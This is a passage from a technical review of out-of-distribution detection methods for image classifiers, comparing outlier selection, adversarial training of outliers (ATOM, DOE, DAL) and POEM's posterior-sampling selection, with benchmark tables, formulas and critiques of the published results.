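That robustness makes the 17-point gap in Chen and colleagues' experiment harder to explain. Their rule keeps a quarter of the candidates, so it can raise contamination at most fourfold. At least 2.5% of the pool would have to be contaminated for the selected outliers to reach 10%, and Chen and colleagues believed the pool's contamination was low. Either the pool held many more CIFAR-100 objects than they thought, or contamination does more damage in their setting, where the network trains from scratch with an extra class. Lookalikes may also matter, since teaching a classifier with a "wolf" class to reject coyotes, which are genuine outliers, could still raise the outlier scores of wolves.

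The results on clean pools are also evidence against favoring the hardest outliers. On CIFAR-100, the shortened series lowered FPR95 by almost nine points with no deliberate contamination of the pool. The shortened series weakens the training signal from any outlier that the network confidently assigns to a class, whether or not that outlier is really ID, so here the detector improved when the hardest outliers counted for less. About four-fifths of the gain came from two of the six test sets, LSUN (resized) and iSUN, and there was hardly any on Places365.

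Fukuda and Aizawa also combined their loss with Li and Vasconcelos's resampling method, which favours hard outliers, and tested it on a pool that was half ID images. Resampling changed FPR95 by less than a point with either loss. They also tried DivOE, which synthesises harder outliers from existing ones, and on CIFAR-100 it made detection about two points worse with either loss. They suggest that a loss that reduces the influence of hard examples may not suit a method that creates them.

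The number of terms $t$ replaces $q$ as the setting to tune. In tests on CIFAR-10 with iSUN as the OOD data, the best value was 20 at 90% contamination and 30 at 50%. For CIFAR-100 it was 300, the highest value tested. With a hundred classes, even a genuine outlier gets very small probabilities for most of them, so a low $t$ would suppress its influence on training too.

*C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weights the outliers individually. It uses clustering to give likely ID images low weights and likely OOD images high ones, and updates the weights during training. Li and Vasconcelos also weight the pool, but their weights rise with the loss, so their method would give a hidden cat a high weight, while *C-WOE* would give it a low one. Lan and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on real-world benchmarks and simulated mixtures.

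*Medix* (2025) filters the pool by gradients. It compares the average gradient over labelled ID images with the median gradient over the pool, taken separately for each parameter. The gap between the two grows as the pool gains OOD images, and a greedy procedure searches for the images that widen it by leaving out one at a time. An image therefore counts as an outlier if it would change the network differently from ID data, regardless of its OOD score.

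### Sorting the pool into three groups

A cat image hidden in the outlier pool could also serve as an extra training example for the "cat" class. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) introduced a benchmark in which the pool contains ID classes and the test sets are divided by what the images show. Its method clusters the labelled and unlabelled images together. When one labelled class dominates a cluster, the method adds the cluster's unlabelled images to that class. It uses the remaining unlabelled images as outliers.

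Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that such a two-way split goes wrong early in training, when the clusters are poor, and that the errors then build on each other. They add a third group, which the network ignores. After 30 epochs on labelled data only, they record the negative energy of every labelled image (higher means more ID-like) and take two quantiles as thresholds. For CIFAR-10 the rule for an unlabelled image is:

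- above the 90th percentile of the labelled images: treat it as ID and give it the network's predicted label;
- below the 30th percentile: treat it as an outlier;
- in between: leave it out of this epoch's training.

If hidden ID images scored the same as the labelled ones, the filter would add 10% of them to the ID data, discard 60% and leave 30% in training as outliers, so it reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it. For CIFAR-100, the lower threshold is stricter, at the 10th percentile.

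The lower threshold acts like a self-adjusting offset, skipping only as many candidates as look like ID data. It also keeps the near-boundary outliers. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images has its boundary at the 5th percentile of their negative energies, well below the 30th, so outliers on both sides of that boundary remain in training.

On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Peng and colleagues reached an FPR95 of 13.06%, compared with 22.79% for ET-OOD, an earlier clustering method, and 50.53% for ordinary outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 60.37%, 76.90% and 80.06%, respectively. Part of the gain came from retraining the network from scratch on the final groups, since FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 19.00% without that step. With retraining but no discard group, it was 20.49%.

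Peng and colleagues also varied the lower threshold on CIFAR-10 and found that a filter can be too strict. With the threshold at the bottom of the labelled range, only images less ID-like than every labelled image counted as outliers, and FPR95 was 49.07%, slightly worse than the 46.03% of a network trained without any outliers. Raising the threshold to the 5th percentile reduced FPR95 to 19.34%, and raising it to the 10th reduced it to 13.69%. FPR95 then stayed between 13% and 16% up to the 50th percentile. Almost all of the improvement came from admitting outliers around the detector's boundary, though the experiment does not isolate difficulty, because raising the threshold adds more outliers as well as harder ones.

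## What does adversarial perturbation of the outliers add?

Late in training, most images in the pool have OOD scores close to 1, so hard outliers become scarce. Adversarial perturbation makes more of them by altering an outlier slightly until the network classifies it as ID data. The network is then trained to classify the altered copy as an outlier too. The alteration is too small to change what the picture shows, so a perturbed brick wall is still a brick wall, however low its OOD score. An unaltered image with an equally low score might actually show an ID class, such as a cat.

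The main reason to perturb outliers during training is that people can also perturb OOD inputs at test time. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary outlier exposure gives no protection against this. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 rose from 3.66% to 99.94% when they changed each OOD image slightly to lower its OOD score.

### ATOM's training objective

ATOM selects outliers as NTOM does and then minimises

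$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log F_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log F_{K+1}(x'+\delta)\right]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, and the condition under the maximum lets each colour value change by at most $\epsilon = 8/255$, about 3% of its range. The inner maximum finds the change that gives the outlier its lowest OOD score. The outer minimisation adjusts the network so that even this copy scores high.

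Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so ATOM approximates it with projected gradient descent. It starts from a random change within the limit and takes five steps. Each step moves every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any value that has passed the limit.

Such small changes matter because they add up across the 3,072 colour values in a 32 × 32 image. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1, and the log-odds of "outlier" change by 0.05 per unit of each value. Moving every value by 8/255 in the worst direction lowers the log-odds by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. An outlier that scored 0.99 now scores 0.44, and the size of its loss gradient with respect to the outlier logit rises from 0.01 to 0.56.

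Chen and colleagues perturb half of the outliers in each batch and leave the other half clean, so that the network also learns to reject ordinary outliers. ATOM ranks the candidates before this step, using unaltered images. An image that scores 0.99 therefore counts as easy, and ATOM may not select it, even if its score would drop sharply under perturbation. Ranking by perturbed score would identify such images, but would require perturbing all 400,000 candidates in every epoch instead of 50,000.

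### Perturbation with and without selection

Since perturbation can make an easy outlier useful, selection might seem redundant. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing one ingredient at a time. They altered the OOD test images in three ways:

- **Perturbed:** changes of up to 8/255, found with 40 gradient steps against the finished detector.
- **Corrupted:** 75 versions of each image (15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five strengths), of which they kept the one with the lowest OOD score.
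- **Both:** the corruption first, then the perturbation.

The results are FPR95 figures, averaged over six OOD test sets:

| ID data | Training | Perturbed | Corrupted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Perturbation only (random outliers) | 44.31 | 42.28 | 65.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Selection only (NTOM) | 99.90 | 30.58 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 20.55 | 25.26 | 38.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Perturbation only (random outliers) | 70.33 | 99.70 | 99.80 |
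| CIFAR-100 | Selection only (NTOM) | 99.97 | 98.17 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 38.72 | 93.15 | 93.44 |

Adding selection to perturbation roughly halves the error on perturbed inputs, though selection alone does not reduce it. None of the three detectors had trained on corrupted images, and on CIFAR-10 selection helped more against them than perturbation did. On CIFAR-100, every detector accepted more than 93% of the corrupted images. The corruption test is strict because a detector fails on an image if it accepts any of the 75 corrupted versions.

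It is less clear that selection helped because the selected outliers were hard. ATOM's FPR95 on perturbed inputs varied with the offset as follows:

| ID data | Random outliers | $q$ = 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | – | 7.02 | 39.61 | 52.39 | 59.72 | 66.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.31 | 36.80 | 20.55 | 24.93 | 22.39 | 21.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.33 | 68.32 | 34.66 | 40.37 | 38.72 | 62.66 |

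For SVHN, harder outliers clearly worked better. For CIFAR-10, the easiest quarter of candidates gave half the error of random outliers and did almost as well as the best setting. The hardest quarter did much worse. For CIFAR-100, the hardest quarter was barely better than a random sample. Contamination could again explain the poor results of both the hardest and the random outliers.

Chen and colleagues also ran these experiments only once, but the gaps between ATOM and its two reduced versions are too large to be noise. The network architecture and the outlier pool affected the results just as much, as a comparison with ACET shows. ACET, a method from Hein and colleagues, perturbs random outliers and uses the uniform target. On CIFAR-10, ATOM's FPR95 on perturbed inputs was 54 points lower than ACET's with DenseNet but under 7 points lower with WideResNet. Replacing Tiny Images with ImageNet-RC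 as the outlier pool cut ACET's FPR95 from 74.45% to 17.10%, without any selection. ATOM still did better with that pool, at 7.46%.

Two of the six test sets account for most of ATOM's average on CIFAR-10. ATOM accepted more than 52% of perturbed images from both LSUN (resized) and iSUN, but only about 4.5% on average from the other four. A stronger attack, with 100 steps and five random restarts, raised the average acceptance rate from 20.55% to 26.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.72% to 45.11% on CIFAR-100.

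### Attacks on the ID images

A perturbation can also make a detector reject an ID image, such as a traffic sign. ATOM's objective does nothing to prevent this, because it perturbs only the outliers. *HALO* (2025) points out the same limitation in ACET.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, measured how much this matters. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 to the ID images, the OOD images or both. Their comparison included ALOE, which perturbs ID images as well as outliers during training. It also included their own method, ATD, which trains a detector on features from a network that already resists perturbation. ATD's outliers are partly real images and partly features from a generator. These are the AUROC figures, in percent:

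| ID data | Method | Unaltered | ID perturbed | OOD perturbed | Both perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 92.5 | 8.9 | 72.8 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 70.1 | 43.8 | 31.7 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 87.7 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 55.3 |

ATOM did far worse than random guessing when the ID images were perturbed. The comparison doesn't include a version of ATOM trained without perturbation, so we can't tell whether ATOM's training made this weakness worse or left it unchanged. The figures for both sides perturbed are the least realistic, since they give the attacker twice the room to alter images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider it more reasonable to perturb one side at a time.

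The result for perturbed OOD images is more surprising, because ATOM trains against this attack. Chen and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 88.94% on CIFAR-10, and 83.78% under their stronger attack, compared with 44.7% here. The different test images are a more likely reason than a stronger attack, since the new attack also took 100 steps and had fewer restarts. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used eight OOD sets, including handwritten digits, birds and flowers, and only three came from the same sources as the original six. ATOM's error had already varied greatly among those six.

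Training a detector to resist perturbed outliers may also make it less resistant to perturbed ID images, and vice versa. In a two-dimensional example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that perturbing only the outliers during training pulled the boundary in around the ID points, while perturbing only the ID points pushed it outwards. Outlier selection is meant to produce a tight boundary, but a tight boundary lets a small change move an ID image across it.

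Later comparisons also show ATOM failing when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images are perturbed, though some of their figures are questionable. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, attacked both with 1,000 steps and report an AUROC of 24.4% for ATOM on CIFAR-10 and 3.6% on CIFAR-100. Their CIFAR-10 results for ATOM and ALOE appear swapped, since they list 82.7% for ATOM and 97.8% for ALOE on unaltered images, roughly the reverse of what Azizmalayeri and colleagues found. If so, ATOM's AUROC under attack is 5.0%, the figure printed for ALOE. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also places ATOM behind ATD and its own method on attacked inputs. It reports an FPR95 of 23.57% for ATOM on unaltered images with CIFAR-10, compared with 1.69% in the original experiments, so the two evaluations evidently differ in more than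 the attack.

### How near should perturbed outliers be?

Mirzaei and colleagues argue that adversarial training needs outliers that are both close to the ID data and varied. For closeness, they analyse a simple case with ID data centred at 0, OOD data centred at $a$ and training outliers centred at $a'$. All three are round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1. When $a$ and $a'$ lie in the same direction, the best detector for the training data puts its boundary halfway to the outliers, at $\|a'\|/2$. If an attacker can move any point by $\epsilon$, the average of the two error rates is

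$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{\|a'\|}{2}-\epsilon\right)\right] + \frac{1}{2}\left[1-\Phi\left(\|a\|-\frac{\|a'\|}{2}-\epsilon\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The first term is the error on ID data and the second the error on OOD data.

Suppose the OOD data lie at distance 4 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. Training outliers at distance 4 give an average error of 6.7%. At distance 6, the boundary is too far out and the error rises to 15.7%. The theorem covers only outliers at least as far away as the OOD data, and in that range nearer outliers give a lower error. But the formula also gives 15.7% for outliers at distance 2, where the boundary cuts into the ID data. The best distance therefore depends on where the OOD data are, which nobody knows during training.

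Variety matters because a detector trained on outliers from only one direction can miss outliers from other directions. If all the training outliers lie to the right of the ID data, the detector accepts anything on the left as ID. Mirzaei and colleagues show that the worst-case error is then 50% when the clusters of data are very tight. Spreading the outliers evenly over a sphere around the ID data reduces that error to zero.

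The RODEO experiments varied the outliers and kept the adversarial training the same. One class at a time served as ID data and the other classes as OOD data, and both ID and OOD images were perturbed at test time. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 15.2% with random noise as outliers and 69.3% with ImageNet photographs. Images that RODEO generated by gradually turning ID images into related but different objects gave 70.2%, hardly any improvement over the photographs. On handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs, AUROC was 11.6% with noise, 42.8% with ImageNet photographs and 94.6% with RODEO's images. Blending ImageNet photographs with ID images also brings outliers closer to the ID data, but it reduced AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 69.3% to 30.8%.

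### Worst-case outliers for ordinary detection

The same idea can be used to improve detection of unaltered OOD images. But real OOD data may look unlike anything in the pool, and changing pixels by 3% does not produce a new kind of image.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, alter the network's weights instead. If a layer multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix $W$, then changing the weights has the same effect as changing the input:

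$$W(I+\alpha A)\,z = W(z+\alpha A z)$$

Here $A$ is the direction of the change and $\alpha$ its strength. Over many layers, a small change in weights can amount to a complicated transformation of every outlier at once. Their method, DOE, looks for the weight change with the largest regret, which is the loss on the transformed outliers minus the lowest loss any network could reach on them. Subtracting that lowest loss keeps the search from settling on outliers that no network could handle. DOE estimates the regret from a gradient, takes one step to increase it, and then trains the network with the resulting weight change applied.

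The FPR95 results on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as the pool and unaltered test images, separate the type of change from the search for the worst one:

| Change during training | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary outlier exposure) | 45.68 |
| Worst-case pixel changes | 45.24 |
| Random weight changes (uniform noise) | 32.50 |
| Worst-case weight changes (DOE) | 25.38 |

Worst-case pixel changes like ATOM's made almost no difference. Random weight changes achieved about two-thirds of DOE's improvement without searching for hard outliers. So most of the gain seems to come from more varied outliers, and a smaller but useful part from harder ones. DOE also scores inputs by their largest logit, which may account for some of its advantage over ordinary outlier exposure.

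Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a bound on the detector's risk, its expected loss on ID and OOD data together. The bound contains the term

$$\alpha L\, W(\text{OOD}, \text{pool})$$

where $\alpha$ is now the weight on the outlier loss and $L$ limits how fast that loss can change as an input changes. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that images from the pool would have to move to match the OOD data. Their method, DAL, trains on the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the pool, which shrinks the term to $\alpha L \max(W-\rho, 0)$. If the OOD data are 5 units away and $\rho$ is 3, only 2 units still count. But a larger $\rho$ also makes the training problem harder, so the lowest risk the network can reach goes up. The best $\rho$ again depends on unknown OOD data, and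 DAL has to choose it by validation.

DAL perturbs the features that the network computes from each outlier rather than its pixels. It takes ten gradient steps to raise the outlier loss, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, and with Tiny Images as the outlier pool, DAL lowered average FPR95 from 4.67% to 2.68% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.14% to 29.68% on CIFAR-100. It also did better than ATOM and POEM, though by less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. Nearly three-quarters of the CIFAR-100 gain came from two of the five test sets, SVHN and iSUN.

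In the same comparison, DOE's advantage over ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 was about 2 points, down from 20. The outlier pool had changed from Tiny ImageNet to Tiny Images, and other training settings differed too. On a harder test, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, DAL reduced FPR95 from 29.40% to 25.45%, while DOE did not improve it (29.75%).

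## How does POEM choose outliers by posterior sampling?

POEM selects unaltered outliers from the pool, as NTOM does, but it favors outliers close to the estimated boundary over the hardest ones and measures closeness with a model drawn at random from those that still fit the data. Ming and colleagues credit the random draw with much of the method's advantage, because it lets POEM select outliers that it would miss if it used only the single best estimate.

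### Exploration and exploitation

Anyone who chooses repeatedly under uncertainty can exploit, by taking the action that looks best now, or explore, by trying an uncertain one in case it turns out better. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three actions that each succeed at a fixed but unknown rate. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in two of five. A greedy rule takes the first action every time, even though five tries are weak evidence and the third action has about an 18% chance of being the best.

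Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. At each turn, it draws one plausible set of success rates from the posterior, the probability distribution over the unknown rates given the results so far. It then takes the action that would be best under those rates and updates the posterior with the result. In the example, it takes the first action 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second almost never. If the third action keeps failing, the posterior narrows and exploration tapers off automatically.

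Ming and colleagues treat selecting an outlier as the action and its boundary score, $-|f(x; w^*)|$, as the reward. Here $f$ is the outlier logit and $w^*$ are the true weights of the boundary, which are unknown. POEM therefore keeps a posterior over the weights and draws one set from it in each epoch.

### One epoch, step by step

The network's last hidden layer represents an image $x$ as a feature vector $\phi(x)$ of $m$ numbers. The classifier computes its $K$ logits from these features. POEM adds a second linear model on the same features, which estimates the outlier logit as $w^\top\phi(x)$. This model is a Bayesian linear regression, so it keeps a Gaussian distribution over $w$ rather than a single best estimate.

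The design comes from *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018), which compared many ways of approximating a neural network's posterior for Thompson sampling. The paper found that Bayesian regression on the last layer's features was robust and easy to tune. Several methods that update the features and the uncertainty estimates together had trouble when they had to make decisions before either had settled.

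Each epoch of POEM has six steps:

1. Draw weights $w$ from the current posterior. In the first epoch, draw them from the prior, the distribution assumed before any data.
2. Take 400,000 random candidates from the pool and compute the boundary score $-|w^\top\phi(x)|$ of each.
3. Keep the 50,000 candidates with the highest scores, which is as many as there are ID training images.
4. Train the network for one epoch on the ID images and these outliers, using the energy loss with a weight of 0.1.
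5. Add the latest features to a queue that covers the last four epochs, and drop the oldest.
6. Recompute the posterior from the queue, with a target logit of +3 for every outlier and −3 for every ID image.

A logit of +3 corresponds to a 95% probability of "outlier", and a logit of −3 corresponds to 5%. Targets of exactly 100% and 0% would require infinite logits.

The posterior in step 6 has a closed form:

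$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sigma^{-2}A^{-1}\Phi y,\; A^{-1}\right), \qquad A = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Sigma^{-1}$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the feature vectors in the queue, and $y$ lists their targets. The assumed variance of the noise in the targets is $\sigma^2$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the zero-mean prior. The paper gives no values for $\sigma^2$ or $\Sigma$.

Ming and colleagues call $A$ the posterior covariance matrix, but it is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance. *Regression*, a textbook chapter on Gaussian processes, derives the same posterior and gives its covariance as $A^{-1}$. The formula in the POEM paper also uses the inverse, so only the name is wrong. However, someone writing code from the description could mistakenly sample with covariance $A$. Every feature vector in the queue adds to $A$, so the samples would then vary more as data accumulated,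 when they should vary less.

POEM's queue saves computation by reusing stored features, so it mixes features from several versions of the network. An old feature vector can distort the regression if the network now represents the same image differently. Riquelme and colleagues instead recomputed the features of all their stored data each time they updated the network, although they noted that this may take too much computation in practice. The stated queue size of 200,000 is also puzzling. At 50,000 outliers and 50,000 ID images per epoch, the queue can hold four epochs of outliers or four epochs of ID images, but not both.

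The energy margins printed in step 4 ($m_{\text{in}} = -7$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -25$) look transposed. They are meant to be the defaults of Liu and colleagues, who explain that the loss penalises energies between the two margins, which makes sense only if $m_{\text{in}}$ is the lower one. With $m_{\text{in}} = -25$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -7$, an ID image and an outlier that both have an energy of −15 incur penalties of $10^2 = 100$ and $8^2 = 64$, which push their energies apart.

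### A worked example

Suppose the network produces only two features, the prior covariance is the identity matrix and the noise variance is 1. The queue holds one ID image with features (1, 0) and one outlier with features (0, 1). Then $\Phi\Phi^\top$ is the identity, $A$ is twice the identity, and the posterior covariance is 0.5 times the identity. The posterior mean is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-3\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + 3\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}-1.5\\1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

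The ID image gets a logit of −1.5 instead of its target of −3 because, with so little data, the prior shrinks the weights halfway to zero.

Now suppose POEM draws $w = (-1, 1.8)$. This is an unremarkable draw, since both weights lie within one standard deviation (0.71) of their means. Three candidates are available:

| Candidate's features | Logit under the mean | Boundary score | Logit under the draw | Boundary score |
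|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | **0** | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | **0** |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.18 | −0.18 |

A greedy rule that uses the posterior mean selects (1, 1), while the draw selects (0.9, 0.5), which is more like the ID image. Over many draws, (0.9, 0.5) would score higher than (1, 1) about 41% of the time. With so little data, always using the mean would exclude a candidate that has a good chance of being closer to the true boundary.

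### POEM against NTOM

Ming and colleagues trained both methods with the same DenseNet network, ImageNet-RC as the pool and the same number of outliers. NTOM uses the extra-class loss and POEM the energy loss, so they also ran POEM with NTOM's loss. The results are FPR95 figures averaged over the usual six test sets:

| ID data | NTOM ($q$ = 0) | POEM, extra-class loss | POEM, energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
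| CIFAR-10 | 4.38 | 2.81 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.96 | 17.11 | 15.14 |

The abstract reports relative improvements over NTOM of 42.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.2% on CIFAR-100. With the loss held fixed, the improvements are about 36% and 14%. On CIFAR-100, changing the selection rule lowered FPR95 by 2.85 points and changing the loss lowered it by another 1.97, so about two-fifths of the improvement came from the loss.

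The results for the full version of POEM are averages over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.16 on CIFAR-100. Its lead over NTOM is three to four times the standard deviation, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same-loss comparison is less secure, because the lead is smaller and the paper does not give the number of runs. NTOM may also have been at a disadvantage, since Chen and colleagues designed it to train on 100,000 outliers per epoch but it had only 50,000 here.

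POEM also did better than NTOM when Tiny Images was the outlier pool. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, POEM's FPR95 was 1.56% and NTOM's was 3.27%, although the two methods again used different losses.

When Ming and colleagues halved the candidate pool, POEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.54% to 4.23%, nearly as high as NTOM's with the full pool. AUROC barely changed, from 99.40% to 99.29%, so their description of the method as insensitive to pool size fits AUROC but does not fit FPR95 well. The result supports selecting near the boundary, because finding 50,000 outliers among only 200,000 candidates means keeping a quarter of them instead of an eighth, including some further from the boundary.

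The averages also hide one large weakness. On each test set, the publicly released models had these FPR95 figures:

| ID data | LSUN (cropped) | SVHN | Places365 | Textures | LSUN (resized) | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.36 | 0.37 | 1.47 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.85 | 15.52 | 5.92 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

POEM's CIFAR-100 detector rejected every resized LSUN picture but accepted half of the cropped ones, though both sets show the same kinds of scene. Liu and colleagues, who used random outliers from Tiny Images, had found the opposite, with their CIFAR-100 detector accepting 16% of the cropped pictures and 65% of the resized ones. POEM's outlier pool, ImageNet-RC, is a plausible cause. It consists of shrunken photographs, as do the resized LSUN and iSUN sets, so a detector could learn to recognise traces of the shrinking. There are no matching figures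 for NTOM, so it is unclear whether POEM's selection reduced or increased the weakness on cropped pictures.

### Does the random draw matter?

Ming and colleagues attribute POEM's lead over NTOM to a better balance of exploration and exploitation. But POEM differs from NTOM in both the score that ranks the outliers and the way it handles uncertainty, and the two scores rank different images highest even without any random draw.

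The POEM paper's tables are missing a control that replaces the random draw from the posterior with the posterior mean. Russo and colleagues explain that this replacement is the only difference between Thompson sampling and a greedy algorithm. The control would be easy to run because it changes a single line of the algorithm.

The same-loss experiment may have come close to this control by accident. Ming and colleagues write that the outlier logit in that version is the classifier's own output for class $K+1$, but their description leaves unclear whether they took that output directly from the trained network or still fitted a Bayesian regression to get it. If they took it directly, there was no posterior and no draw, and the boundary score alone produced the improvement from 19.96% to 17.11%. If they fitted a regression, the draw may have contributed.

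#### How much the draws vary

Exploration also requires a posterior wide enough for the draws to differ, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, makes clear. The posterior formula gives a rough idea of the width. For an image with features $\phi$, the variance of the logit across draws is $\phi^\top A^{-1}\phi$. Averaged over the $n$ feature vectors in the queue, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\left(A^{-1}\Phi\Phi^\top\right) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 m}{n}$$

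where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose the network has 350 features, the queue holds 200,000 vectors and $\sigma^2$ is 1. The average variance is then at most 0.00175, which is a standard deviation of about 0.04, while the two targets are 6 apart. A shift of that size would probably change only a small part of the selection, so POEM would behave much like its greedy version.

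This estimate has limits, because a larger noise variance would widen the posterior, and the logits of candidates unlike anything in the queue can vary much more. The early epochs also differ. In the first epoch, the weights come from the prior and are unrelated to the real boundary, so the selection is close to arbitrary.

#### What the rewards reveal

POEM gives every selected outlier the same target of 3 plus assumed noise, whether the outlier lies on the boundary or far from it. The result of a selection therefore doesn't show how good the selection was, as it would in an ordinary bandit problem (the standard name for problems like the three-action example). Ming and colleagues write the resulting reward as $|3+v|$, where $v$ is the noise. This reward has the opposite sign to the boundary score, and its expected value is the same for every outlier.

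Ming and colleagues answer this objection in an appendix. They argue that a fixed target is necessary because the true probability that an image is an outlier is not available. Their conference slides also describe the target as an approximate value inferred from the image's label. They add that a fixed target does not stop the method from finding better outliers. POEM picks candidates that lie between the ID data and the outliers it already has, and once these enter the queue, the estimated boundary moves closer to the ID data.

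In the worked example, if the selected candidate (0.9, 0.5) joins the queue with a target of +3, the posterior mean becomes about (−0.44, 2.09). The ID image's logit rises from −1.5 to −0.44, so the boundary is much closer to that image. A candidate at (1, 0.2), close to the ID image, would have the best boundary score in the next round.

But the greedy version also moves the boundary in this direction, without any random draw, though it moves it less in this case. If it adds its own choice, (1, 1), the mean becomes (−0.75, 2.25) and the ID image's logit rises to −0.75. The reply is therefore a good defence of selecting outliers repeatedly near a changing boundary, but a weaker defence of calling the procedure Thompson sampling.

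POEM also has less to explore than a bandit algorithm does. A gambler learns a slot machine's payout only by playing it, but POEM has the target for every candidate before it selects any. It has also computed the features of all 400,000 candidates to score them, so it could fit the regression to the whole set. The remaining unknown is how training on a given outlier will change the network. Varied selections might help with that, though NTOM also gets some variety because the candidates are new and the network changes in every epoch.

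Exploration can be very useful when a system gets real feedback. Russo and colleagues simulated a system that recommends 100 out of 1,000 items at a time and learns from the responses. They measured regret, the total reward lost by not always making the best choice. Thompson sampling had a regret of 72, compared with 135 for greedy selection. With a less accurate prior, the figures were 82 and 102. Exploration helped in both cases, but the size of the benefit depended on the prior.

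#### What the theory covers

Ming and colleagues also point to regret guarantees for Thompson sampling with Bayesian linear regression. These guarantees assume fixed features and feedback that depends on the chosen action, whereas POEM's features change in every epoch and its feedback is constant. Low regret would also mean only that the method selected many outliers with high boundary scores, while the goal is a detector that works on OOD data. Riquelme and colleagues warn that Thompson sampling never takes an action that has no chance of being the best, even if the action would be informative. POEM therefore never selects an outlier far from every plausible boundary, although it might add useful variety. Ming and colleagues' own theorem concerns the benefit of high boundary scores, not the random draw.

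### When small features look like closeness

The third candidate in the worked example, (0, 0.1), points in the same direction as the known outlier, (0, 1), and has none of the ID image's feature. Yet its boundary score under the posterior mean is −0.15, compared with −1.5 for the known outlier, because its features are a tenth of the size. It scores higher than (0.9, 0.5) under the mean and higher than (1, 1) under the draw.

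This happens because the regression, as printed, has no intercept (a constant added to the weighted sum). An image whose features are all zero therefore gets a logit of zero whatever the weights are, so it always lies on the estimated boundary. Neither more data nor random draws can correct this. *Regression* points out that a linear model's uncertainty grows with the size of its input. In the example, the logit's standard deviation across draws is 0.07 for the candidate at (0, 0.1) and 1 for the candidate at (1, 1), so the first looks close to the boundary in nearly every draw.

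Such outliers may also be useless for training. The printed formula for the classifier has no intercept either, so an image with near-zero features has $K$ logits near zero and an energy of about $-\log K$, which is −2.3 for ten classes and −4.6 for a hundred. Both values are above $m_{\text{out}}$, whether it is −5, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, or −7, as in POEM with the margins swapped. The energy loss on these outliers is then zero, because the detector already rejects them by a sufficient margin.

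The energy loss could shrink outliers' features, because that is one way to raise their energy. The regression would partly compensate, since fitting a target of +3 to smaller features requires larger weights. Ming and colleagues do not report the feature sizes of the outliers they selected, so it is unclear how often small features distort the selection in practice.

The standard fix is to append a constant 1 to every feature vector, which gives the regression an intercept. If the intercept fitted to the data were +2, an image with near-zero features would get a logit of about 2 and a boundary score of about −2, so POEM would usually not select it. The fix helps only when the fitted boundary lies away from the origin. It would not help in the two-image example, where the intercept would average zero because the ID image and the outlier mirror each other.

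Even with an intercept, the regression's boundary would differ from the finished detector's, because POEM discards the regression at test time and scores images by their energy. An outlier with even odds under the regression may be far from the energy threshold. Selecting outliers by their distance from that threshold would remove the mismatch. It would also eliminate the regression, the queue, and the posterior from which POEM samples.

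## Why should near-boundary outliers need fewer examples?

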